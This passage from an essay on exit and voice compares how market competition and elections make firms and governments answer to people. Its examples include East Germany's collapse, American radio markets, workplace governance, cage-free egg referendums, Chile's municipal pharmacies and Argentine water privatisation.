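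Land also makes leaving a less effective response to bad services, because owners can't take it with them. Suppose bad services make a house worth $800 a year less to live in, and buyers expect this to continue. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the price of the house falls by about $16,000, so an owner who sells and leaves still takes the loss. The buyer accepts the bad services because the house is cheaper, and the city still has a household to tax.

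If the city taxes property at one per cent of its value, it would collect $160 a year less from that house. The American economist William Fischel has argued that the risk to house prices also makes homeowners unusually attentive local voters. If he is right, homeowners may put more pressure on the city because they can't escape the loss by moving. Tenants don't face the same loss and can leave more easily, but they have less reason to pay attention while they stay.

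Richer people also find it easier to move. Hirschman blamed unequal mobility, made worse by racial discrimination, for the partial ruin of America's big cities. Residents who could afford to leave did, and those who remained had less money to pay for services. Detroit lost about 60 per cent of its population between 1950 and 2010 and went bankrupt in 2013. The decline of its car industry was a major cause, so the city government was not solely to blame. The loss of over a million residents didn't prompt a recovery, but the city government survived it.

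Somin accepts that moving has become harder for poor Americans, and mostly blames zoning rules that stop people from building homes in prosperous areas. Local governments make many of these rules, often with the support of existing homeowners. One town's voters can therefore prevent people in a worse-run town from leaving it. Somin would loosen zoning, and would also move more decisions from the federal government to states and towns, because Americans can escape federal policy only by leaving the country.

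Martin argues in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* that when some people can leave an organisation, the pressure this puts on it also benefits those who can't. This seems right if the organisation has to treat everyone alike. A city that repairs its main roads to keep wealthy residents also helps bus passengers, but it could instead offer those residents a tax cut and leave the roads unrepaired.

Somin argues that Hirschman's worry that the best critics will leave first applies only if those critics could win reforms that others couldn't, choose to leave anyway, and have ways out that others lack. He asks why people who could get what they want by complaining would leave. They might do so because a campaign to improve a school may take five years, and by then the campaigner's child will have left it. Somin also cites studies finding that school vouchers improved the public schools that some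 pupils left. These studies are better evidence than either side's reasoning, but they concern leaving a service, which is much easier than leaving a government.

### When money can leave

Money can leave a country more easily than households can. Hirschman quotes Adam Smith's observation that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where the land lies, while an owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world". The French philosopher Montesquieu welcomed the mobility of capital in the eighteenth century, because rulers could no longer seize wealth that merchants could send abroad. Hirschman was less pleased, because he thought the rich now often moved their money to block fair taxes or social reforms, especially in small countries. The threat of moving money abroad can therefore make a government responsive to the owners of capital and less responsive to everyone else.

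Bordignon's *Exit and Voice* (2015) models how competition among governments affects politicians. In the model, good politicians serve voters and bad ones want only to enrich themselves. Voters can't observe which kind is in office, or whether public services have become more expensive to provide. A bad politician can take as much as possible and lose the next election. Alternatively, he can imitate a good politician who faces high costs, pocket the difference, and take everything in a second term.

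Governments compete for capital by keeping taxes on it low, which leaves less money for a bad politician to take. Voters can also compare their own government with a similar one nearby, which economists call yardstick competition. A mayor who says fuel prices forced taxes up will struggle to explain why a neighbouring town that pays the same prices has lower taxes.

The figures below are a simplified illustration of Bordignon's argument. A bad politician can take 100 in a term, or 60 if capital can leave. Imitating a good politician brings in 15 in the first term and ensures re-election, but if voters can compare governments, the chance of re-election falls to half. The politician counts second-term gains at 80 per cent of their value. A replacement has a 40 per cent chance of being bad.

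| | Gain from taking everything now | Gain from imitating first | Choice | Voters' expected loss over two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 100 | 15 + 80 = 95 | Take everything | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Capital can leave | 60 | 15 + 48 = 63 | Imitate | 15 + 60 = 75 |
| Capital can leave and voters compare governments | 60 | 15 + 24 = 39 | Take everything | 60 + 24 = 84 |

When capital can leave, bad politicians behave better in their first term but are more likely to be re-elected. When voters can compare governments, they identify bad politicians sooner, but those politicians have less reason to behave well before they are caught. In this example, the extra information increases the voters' loss from 75 to 84 because the politician stops pretending to be good.

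Comparing governments would help voters if the numbers were different. Bordignon finds that comparison always benefits voters if politicians don't change their strategy in response. Competition for capital is less certain to help, partly because it also deprives good governments of a useful tax. Voters may still gain from having both, since competition for capital limits what bad politicians can take and comparison makes them easier to identify.

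### East Germany from 1949 to 1990

A government that is losing people can also lock them in. In the late 1950s about 15 in every thousand Irish people emigrated each year, and Ireland adopted an economic plan to keep them at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open whether the plan had worked or Britain had fewer jobs to offer. Communist East Germany faced a similar loss, with more than two and a half million people having left for West Germany by the early 1960s, according to Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993).

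Emigration is seldom as easy as it was for East Germans before the Berlin Wall. West Germany was richer, had the same language and gave them citizenship automatically. On 13 August 1961 the East German government closed the border in Berlin and began building the Wall, where its guards shot people who tried to escape. A phone company can make its contracts hard to cancel, but it can't use force to keep its customers.

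Most East Germans could not leave, yet open opposition remained rare for decades. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, and people had good reason to think they would crush another. Gehlbach, drawing on Hirschman's figures, reports that at least 10,000 people a year still reached the West. The government also encouraged some of its loudest critics to leave.

In 1989 East Germans began to leave and protest at the same time, although they had previously tended to do one or the other. Hirschman (1993) examined why in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Hungary began dismantling the fence along its Austrian border that May, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross freely. Within three days 15,000 had arrived in the West. Police violently dispersed 25,000 demonstrators in Leipzig on 2 October. A week later 70,000 people marched there, and 120,000 marched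 the week after.

Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others shouted that they were staying. Activists told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us".

Hirschman thought the departures had revealed how weak the government had become. If it couldn't stop people from crossing a border, it might not be able to stop a march. Those who remained could also see from each departure that other people were unhappy, so they were less likely to be alone if they protested. Gehlbach adds that protest had become safer because the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies. In his own model, an easier exit makes people less likely to organise, so something else must have outweighed that effect. He also cites Pfaff and Kim, who compared East German districts and found that protest increased with emigration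 up to a point, then declined as more people left.

Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader since 1971, lost office on 18 October 1989. By early November about 10,000 people were leaving the country each day, and hospitals, factories and public transport were short of staff. The Wall opened on 9 November. In a free election the following March, voters favoured parties that promised rapid unification with West Germany, and on 3 October 1990 East Germany ceased to exist.

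People can bring down a state by leaving it and protesting against it, but East Germany survived its citizens' discontent for forty years. It fell only after it had lost Soviet protection, Hungary had opened a way out, and West Germany, a richer neighbour, was ready to accept everyone who came.

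## Whose wants count: customers, voters and people who are neither

Even if a company lost money every time it disappointed a customer, it could still ignore people who can't afford its product, because they have no business to take elsewhere. An elected government can likewise ignore people who have no vote. A company also has more reason to please customers who spend more, while each voter has only one vote.

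### Dollars and heads

Suppose ten households disagree about how to use an empty site in a town centre. Nine families would each pay $10 a week for a playground, and a dentist would pay $200 a week to park there. An owner who wants the most rent will choose the dentist, because the families would pay only $90 between them. If the ten households voted on what the council should do with the site, the playground would win by nine to one. The owner and the council would make different choices even if each responded perfectly to the pressure they face.

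Defenders of the market can say that spending shows how much a person would give up to get something, which a vote doesn't. A vote counts the same whether losing would ruin the voter or hardly be noticed. The dentist's $200 shows that she would give up more for the car park than all nine families together would for the playground. If the council owned the site, it could rent it to her, give each family $15, which they would prefer to a playground worth $10 to each of them, and have $65 left over. But a private owner keeps the $200, so in an ordinary sale the families get nothing.

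Defenders of equal votes can reply that what people will pay depends on what they have. If the dentist has $4,000 a week to spend and each family has $100, she is offering 5 per cent of her money and they are offering 10 per cent of theirs. A society could meet this objection by redistributing income first, as Buchanan suggested, and then letting people bid. That would not satisfy everyone who favours equal votes, because many democrats also think that anyone who must obey a law has an equal claim to a say in it, however rich or keen they are.

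Equal votes can also produce cruel results. If each of the nine families valued the playground at only ten cents, and the tenth household needed the site for a dialysis clinic, the vote would still go nine to one for the playground. Stigler pointed out that a minority in a legislature can trade its support on other matters for the one thing it cares about, but ten neighbours deciding about a single site have no other votes to trade.

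Real markets and elections differ less than this example suggests. Twenty-one families at $10 each would outbid the dentist, and many big retailers prosper by selling to customers with modest incomes. Rich people such as the Wallenbergs can have much more influence over a government than a single vote provides. Markets tend to serve people worst when they have little money and want something that few others want.

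### Ties and radio stations

Milton Friedman, like Mises before him, thought that most goods can be supplied without somebody having to lose, unlike a site that can hold a playground or a car park but not both. In a 1962 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), he called the market "in political terms, a system of proportional representation". A man who wants a blue tie can buy one even if everybody else wears red, whereas a vote on ties would make him wear red too.

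The economist Joel Waldfogel answered him in *The Tyranny of the Market*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Waldfogel argued that small groups go unserved when different groups want different things and the product has high fixed costs, which the seller must pay however few people buy it. The problem hardly arises with ties, which are cheap to make in small numbers, but it does arise with radio.

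A market can fail to serve a small group even when a service is worth more to its members, in dollars, than it costs to provide. Suppose a radio station costs $1 million a year to run and advertisers pay $20 a year for each regular listener, so a station needs 50,000 listeners to survive. A city where 400,000 people want country music and 40,000 want gospel will have country stations but no gospel station. The gospel fans might value one at $30 a year each, or $1.2 million altogether, but listeners don't pay for broadcast radio, and advertisers would pay only $800,000.

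Waldfogel found something like this in American radio listening figures. A larger share of Black residents listened in cities with larger Black populations, while the number of white residents had no effect on Black listening. It did affect newspaper readership, because a typical city had only one major paper. Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with more white residents, where the paper was closer to white readers' tastes. Black readers got a less suitable newspaper because of what their neighbours wanted, whereas a man can buy a blue tie even if his neighbours prefer red.

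Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated the size of the imbalance in radio. They estimated stations' costs and the audience for each kind of station, then calculated how a planner would have to weight different listeners to choose the stations that American cities actually had. The planner would have to count each white listener two to three times as heavily as each Black listener, and each non-Hispanic listener 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as each Hispanic listener. This imbalance can arise even if station owners are not prejudiced, because a station aimed at a large group can spread its costs over more people.

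Some economists were unimpressed by the general argument. The Independent Institute's *Waldfogel’s “Tyranny of the Market”* reports that many commentators found it true but not very significant, and objects to using the word "tyranny" when a man can't get a blue tie. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) praised the account of fixed costs, which explains why nobody stages Beckett in Topeka for an audience of five, but thought Waldfogel too gloomy and would have started with satellite radio. Streaming has since made it cheap to reach scattered listeners, so the critics look right about music, but less so about things that have to be built near the people who use them, such as phone masts and hospital wards.

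Governments can serve small groups that markets leave out, though they don't have to. Waldfogel compared bookshops, which cluster in rich and populous places, with public libraries, which local governments also provide in thinly populated ones. He found that library availability responded about equally to the size of the Black and white populations. In 1983 the US Congress passed a law to encourage drugs for rare diseases, whose patients are too few to decide an election or cover a drug's development costs. Companies that develop such drugs get seven years without direct competition. The patients needed other voters to tolerate the expense, which voters do more readily for illness than for minority tastes such as gospel music.

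### Neighbours, foreigners and the unborn

Pressure from customers can make a firm treat other people worse. A dye works can pour its waste into the river or spend an extra $1 a shirt on cleaning it. If a rival doesn't clean its waste and shoppers can't tell the shirts apart, the firm that does has to charge more and loses customers. People downstream who drink the water may never buy a shirt from either firm, so they need a right to sue, or a government that makes both firms clean up.

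People can hold a government to account through elections only if they can vote in them. In the 1970s and 1980s, sulphur from British power stations fell as acid rain on Norway and Sweden, where it damaged lakes and killed fish. Most of the stations belonged to the British state. Norwegian anglers didn't buy the stations' electricity and couldn't vote in British elections, so they couldn't apply pressure as customers or voters. Britain accepted large cuts only in the late 1980s, after years of complaints from other governments.

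*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, a commentary in The Strategist on a 2026 dispute over military uses of an AI company's models, contrasts companies, which sell to customers, with democratic states, which are accountable to all their people. This common contrast overstates how accountable states are. Children can't vote, nor can many immigrants who have paid taxes for years, and a state's decisions about trade, war and pollution also affect foreigners.

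Markets are more open than elections to some people who can't vote. A phone company gains as much from a foreigner's $20 as from a citizen's, and it will serve a child if somebody pays the bill. People not yet born have neither money nor votes. Ownership gives them a little protection, because someone who plants slow-growing trees can sell the land for more to a buyer who expects to fell them. But nobody owns the climate, so nobody can profit in this way from preserving it. Voters may care about their grandchildren, but grandchildren who inherit a government's debts can't vote that government out.

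### Workers who can quit

Workers depend on a firm more than most customers do, and customers may reward the firm for treating its workers badly. A shopper who chooses the fastest delivery gives the company a reason to hurry its warehouse staff. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in her 2017 book *Private Government* that employers govern their workers in much the same sense that states govern citizens. Bosses give orders, keep watch and punish disobedience, but workers usually can't vote them out.

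Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, sets out her case and the objections to it. Her examples include rules that reach well outside working hours. Early in the twentieth century, Ford supervisors visited workers' homes unannounced to check that the homes were clean and the workers did not drink. More recently, Penn State University threatened to add $100 a month to the health insurance premiums of staff who didn't fill in a survey with questions about their sexual and reproductive choices.

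Anderson considers four ways to limit this power: making it easier to leave, requiring bosses to follow known rules, giving workers constitutional rights, and giving them a voice in running the firm. She favours the last, for example by having workers' representatives share control with the owners' representatives. Rules and rights can prevent some abuses, but somebody has to enforce them, and they don't make managers answer to the people they manage.

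The economist Arnold Kling had already replied to an earlier version of her argument on Econlib (2012). He wrote that someone who dislikes how Walmart treats its staff can work for Costco, which treats its staff very differently. He ranked the ability to leave as powerful for customers, harder to use but still effective for workers, and absent for citizens. One reader objected that citizens can emigrate, so the difference is one of degree. Another replied that the difference is still enormous, since there are a couple of hundred countries and millions of employers. Friedman (1981) makes the same general claim in *Capitalism and Freedom*, that other employers protect a worker from coercion just as other sellers protect a customer.

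How well they protect the worker depends on what it costs her to quit. A woman who earns $800 a week and needs ten weeks to find a similar job loses $8,000 in pay. If she expects to keep the new job for four years, her boss can make her current job up to $2,000 a year worse before she would gain by leaving. That is as much as the neglectful council in the earlier example could get away with, and far more than the phone company could. If she finds another job before she resigns and misses only a week's pay, the figure drops to $200 a year. Kling's ranking therefore seems right for workers whose skills are in demand, but in a town with one large employer, leaving a job may be at least as hard as moving house.

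Cetty stresses that many defences of quitting assume full employment, which is rare. He also doubts that staying in a job shows that a worker is satisfied with it. Anderson's critics argue that an intrusive employer has to pay more to attract staff, so workers can sell some of their freedom at a price they accept. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality in the Workplace* (2019) quotes a reply to Anderson whose writer wants people to be able to choose between a democratic workplace that may pay less and an undemocratic one that may pay more. Cetty answers that trading freedom for pay requires bargaining power that most workers lack.

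In 1994, Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats, though older corporations still had to. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded just before and just after the change. Worker representation had no clear effect on wages and seems to have increased investment, so fears that it would ruin firms look exaggerated. But the other board members can always outvote workers who hold only a third of the seats, so the comparison provides little evidence about the stronger voice that Anderson wants.

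### People who vote to ban the eggs they buy

Even people who are both customers and voters may ask for different things in the two roles. Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?* reports that 63 per cent of California voters supported a ban on small cages for laying hens in 2008, although 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs that Californians bought came from such cages. Shops also sold cage-free eggs, but these cost about $1 a dozen more, a premium of 56 per cent, in supermarket data cited by Bovay and Sumner (2013). Farmers who kept hens in small cages were therefore meeting customers' demand through a practice that voters chose to ban.

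The simplest explanation is that the shoppers and the referendum voters were different people. Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, suggested that the two groups may differ in background and attitudes. For instance, a vegan who never buys eggs can still vote for the ban.

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this with real food and real money. Each participant could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie, and if the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that about 80 per cent of those who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. The same people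 shopped and voted, so a difference between voters and shoppers can't explain that result, though it may still explain part of the gap in California.

Most people in the experiment voted to ban the cheaper cookie, even though they had just turned down the more expensive one. After a ban, between 22 and 43 per cent of those who had bought cookies bought none, depending on how the experiment was set up. The votes count against some writers' view that voters don't know what a ban will cost them. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* asks whether the vote on cage-free eggs would have gone the same way if the ballot had shown both prices.

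Shoppers might also buy caged eggs because they overestimate how well the hens live. Clear information about the eggs narrowed the gap between votes and purchases a little, but the share of people who voted for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs.

A more flattering possibility is that people see that a ban would free more hens for the same money. A household that buys 20 dozen eggs a year would pay $20 extra for cage-free ones and free roughly one hen from a cage. Under a ban, the household would pay the same $20 and every hen would be freed. Someone could sensibly decline to buy cage-free eggs and still vote for the ban.

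A less flattering explanation is that people vote for whatever makes them feel good, because a single vote is unlikely to change the result and leave them worse off. If each other member of a group is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result about 38 per cent of the time in a group of five and 11 per cent in a group of fifty. Members of the larger group therefore risk less by voting for what feels good.

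Both explanations predict a wider gap in larger groups, but the experiment found a wider gap in the smaller ones. This is only weak evidence against them, because even fifty cookies contain too few eggs to make much difference to any hen, and a one-in-nine chance of deciding the outcome is far higher than a voter's chance in a state election. Lusk was left with the possibility that people have more public-spirited wants as voters than as shoppers, as Buchanan had expected, but he admitted that this was not a very satisfying answer.

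Lusk's *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* reports a separate survey of more than 3,500 people by Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk. Most preferred a mixture of public and private action, but close to 20 per cent said they would vote for a law to deal with a social problem and would not give their own money. The purchases of these people understate how much they care if they want a rule that binds everyone, since no shop can sell them one, but their votes overstate it if they are only enjoying a free gesture.

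### Chile's municipal pharmacies

In Chile, voters and customers put pressure on pharmacies at the same time. Three chains had about 80 per cent of the private pharmacy market and were found guilty of colluding in an antitrust case. In October 2015 a left-wing mayor opened a non-profit municipal pharmacy and became much more popular. Mayors from every party copied the idea, many in the months before the October 2016 local elections. By the end of 2018, 146 of the country's 344 counties had a municipal pharmacy.

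*The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) compared private pharmacies' prices and sales before and after these openings. The opening dates varied partly because of unexpected delays in health permits, which helped to separate the effect of the new pharmacies from other changes. The municipal pharmacies charged about a third of the private price for the same drugs, but they were less convenient. Most people had at least a dozen private pharmacies closer to home, and the municipal ones had shorter opening hours, longer waits and far fewer brands.

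After 18 months, private pharmacies in Chile had lost about 4 per cent of their sales and had raised their prices by 1 per cent. In the Dominican Republic, by contrast, new grocers had pushed the older shops' prices down. Atal and colleagues attribute the Chilean price rise to the loss of customers who were more sensitive to price. For example, a private pharmacy might pay $6 for a drug that sixty customers would buy at up to $12 and forty at no more than $10. It makes $400 by charging all hundred $10 and only $360 by charging sixty of them $12, so it charges $10. If a municipal pharmacy then attracts twenty of the forty, charging $10 makes only $320, so the private pharmacy does better to raise its price to $12, which leaves its remaining customers worse off.

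People who switched to a municipal pharmacy saved an estimated $144 a year, while those who stayed with a private one paid $2.20 more. In dollars, the pharmacies did more good than harm, with an average saving of $3.50 across everybody, but the people who lost money outnumbered those who saved by more than twenty to one.

Voters do not seem to have punished the mayors for this, perhaps because hardly anyone notices $2.20 a year. Shortly before the 2016 election, the researchers gave leaflets about the local municipal pharmacy to randomly chosen customers leaving private pharmacies in Santiago. About 28 per cent of those who got no leaflet later said they had voted for the sitting mayor, and the share was about 6 points higher among those who got one. But only 514 of the 826 participants answered the later survey, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

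An average municipal pharmacy lost about $164,000 a year, and consumers in an average county saved about $179,000. Atal and colleagues found no improvement in health, although they couldn't rule out a fall of about a tenth in avoidable hospital stays. Private pharmacies cluster in richer areas, and mayors tended to open municipal ones in richer, denser counties too, usually close to existing shops, so the new pharmacies didn't fill the gaps that private ones had left. The mayors were responding to customers who were angry about the prices at the pharmacies they already had. People with no pharmacy nearby had less to gain from either market or electoral pressure.

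### Private water in Argentina

In the 1990s, about 30 per cent of Argentina's municipalities handed their water services to private companies. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared changes in child mortality in these municipalities with changes in those that kept their water services public. Child mortality fell by 8 per cent where companies took over, and by 26 per cent in the poorest areas.

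Municipalities chose whether to privatise their water services, so those that did might have been improving for other reasons. To check this, Galiani and colleagues looked at causes of death separately. Privatisation was linked to fewer child deaths from infections and parasites, which dirty water can spread, but not clearly to deaths from causes unrelated to water. This makes it much more likely that changes in the water service reduced the deaths. Poor families had the most to gain because many richer ones were already connected to the water network.

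These families had been voters, but years of elections had not brought them clean water. Competition for customers hadn't either, because households could not choose between water companies. In Buenos Aires, the national government awarded the contract in 1993 to the bidder that offered the lowest charges, and required it to extend the network. Officeholders had decided who would get water, and the company, which gained a paying customer with each new connection, had a reason to lay the pipes and did so. But the government froze charges during the economic crisis of 2002, fell out with the company, and took the service back in 2006.

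### Contracts that outlast the mayor

In 1993 everyone in Buenos Aires could see that the city needed more pipes, so the government could write them into the contract. *Does privatisation of public services reduce government accountability for quality problems?* (Ellman, 2005), a preliminary paper, is about needs that nobody foresees. In early 2005 the chef Jamie Oliver's television programmes turned the British public against the food in state schools, and the government promised to improve it. But some new schools couldn't take junk food off the menu because they were locked into 25-year contracts with private companies.

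In Ellman's model, a mayor who runs school kitchens directly can order the manager to change the menu and replace one who refuses. A private caterer with a long contract can demand a share of the benefit. If healthier food is worth $100,000 to the town and adds $60,000 to the caterer's costs, the caterer might hold out for $80,000, leaving the town a gain of $20,000 instead of $40,000. If finding out what children should eat and getting the council to act takes $30,000 worth of effort, it is worthwhile with public kitchens but not with private ones. Parents therefore have less reason to campaign when the kitchens are private, and the mayor has less reason to listen. Parents and the mayor also discourage each other, because campaigning is pointless if the mayor won't listen, and the mayor can ignore parents who don't campaign.

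The same contract may still save money, since a caterer who keeps the savings has more reason to cut costs. Ellman presents a trade-off between cheaper and more responsive service, and expects it to be sharpest when contracts are long. He also thinks mayors will privatise more often than the typical voter would like.

Privatising a service can also help a mayor avoid blame. If a private company runs the school kitchens, parents can infer less from bad dinners about whether the mayor is lazy or incompetent, so they have less reason to vote for somebody else. This doesn't always work, because voters can blame the mayor for choosing the company or signing a bad contract.

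Contracts that run past an election also make it harder for the opposition to promise changes. A candidate who wins after promising better school dinners has to buy them from the caterer already under contract. The caterer can charge even more for the change, knowing that breaking the promise would damage the new mayor's reputation. A challenger who foresees this may not make the promise, leaving parents who want better food with nobody to vote for.
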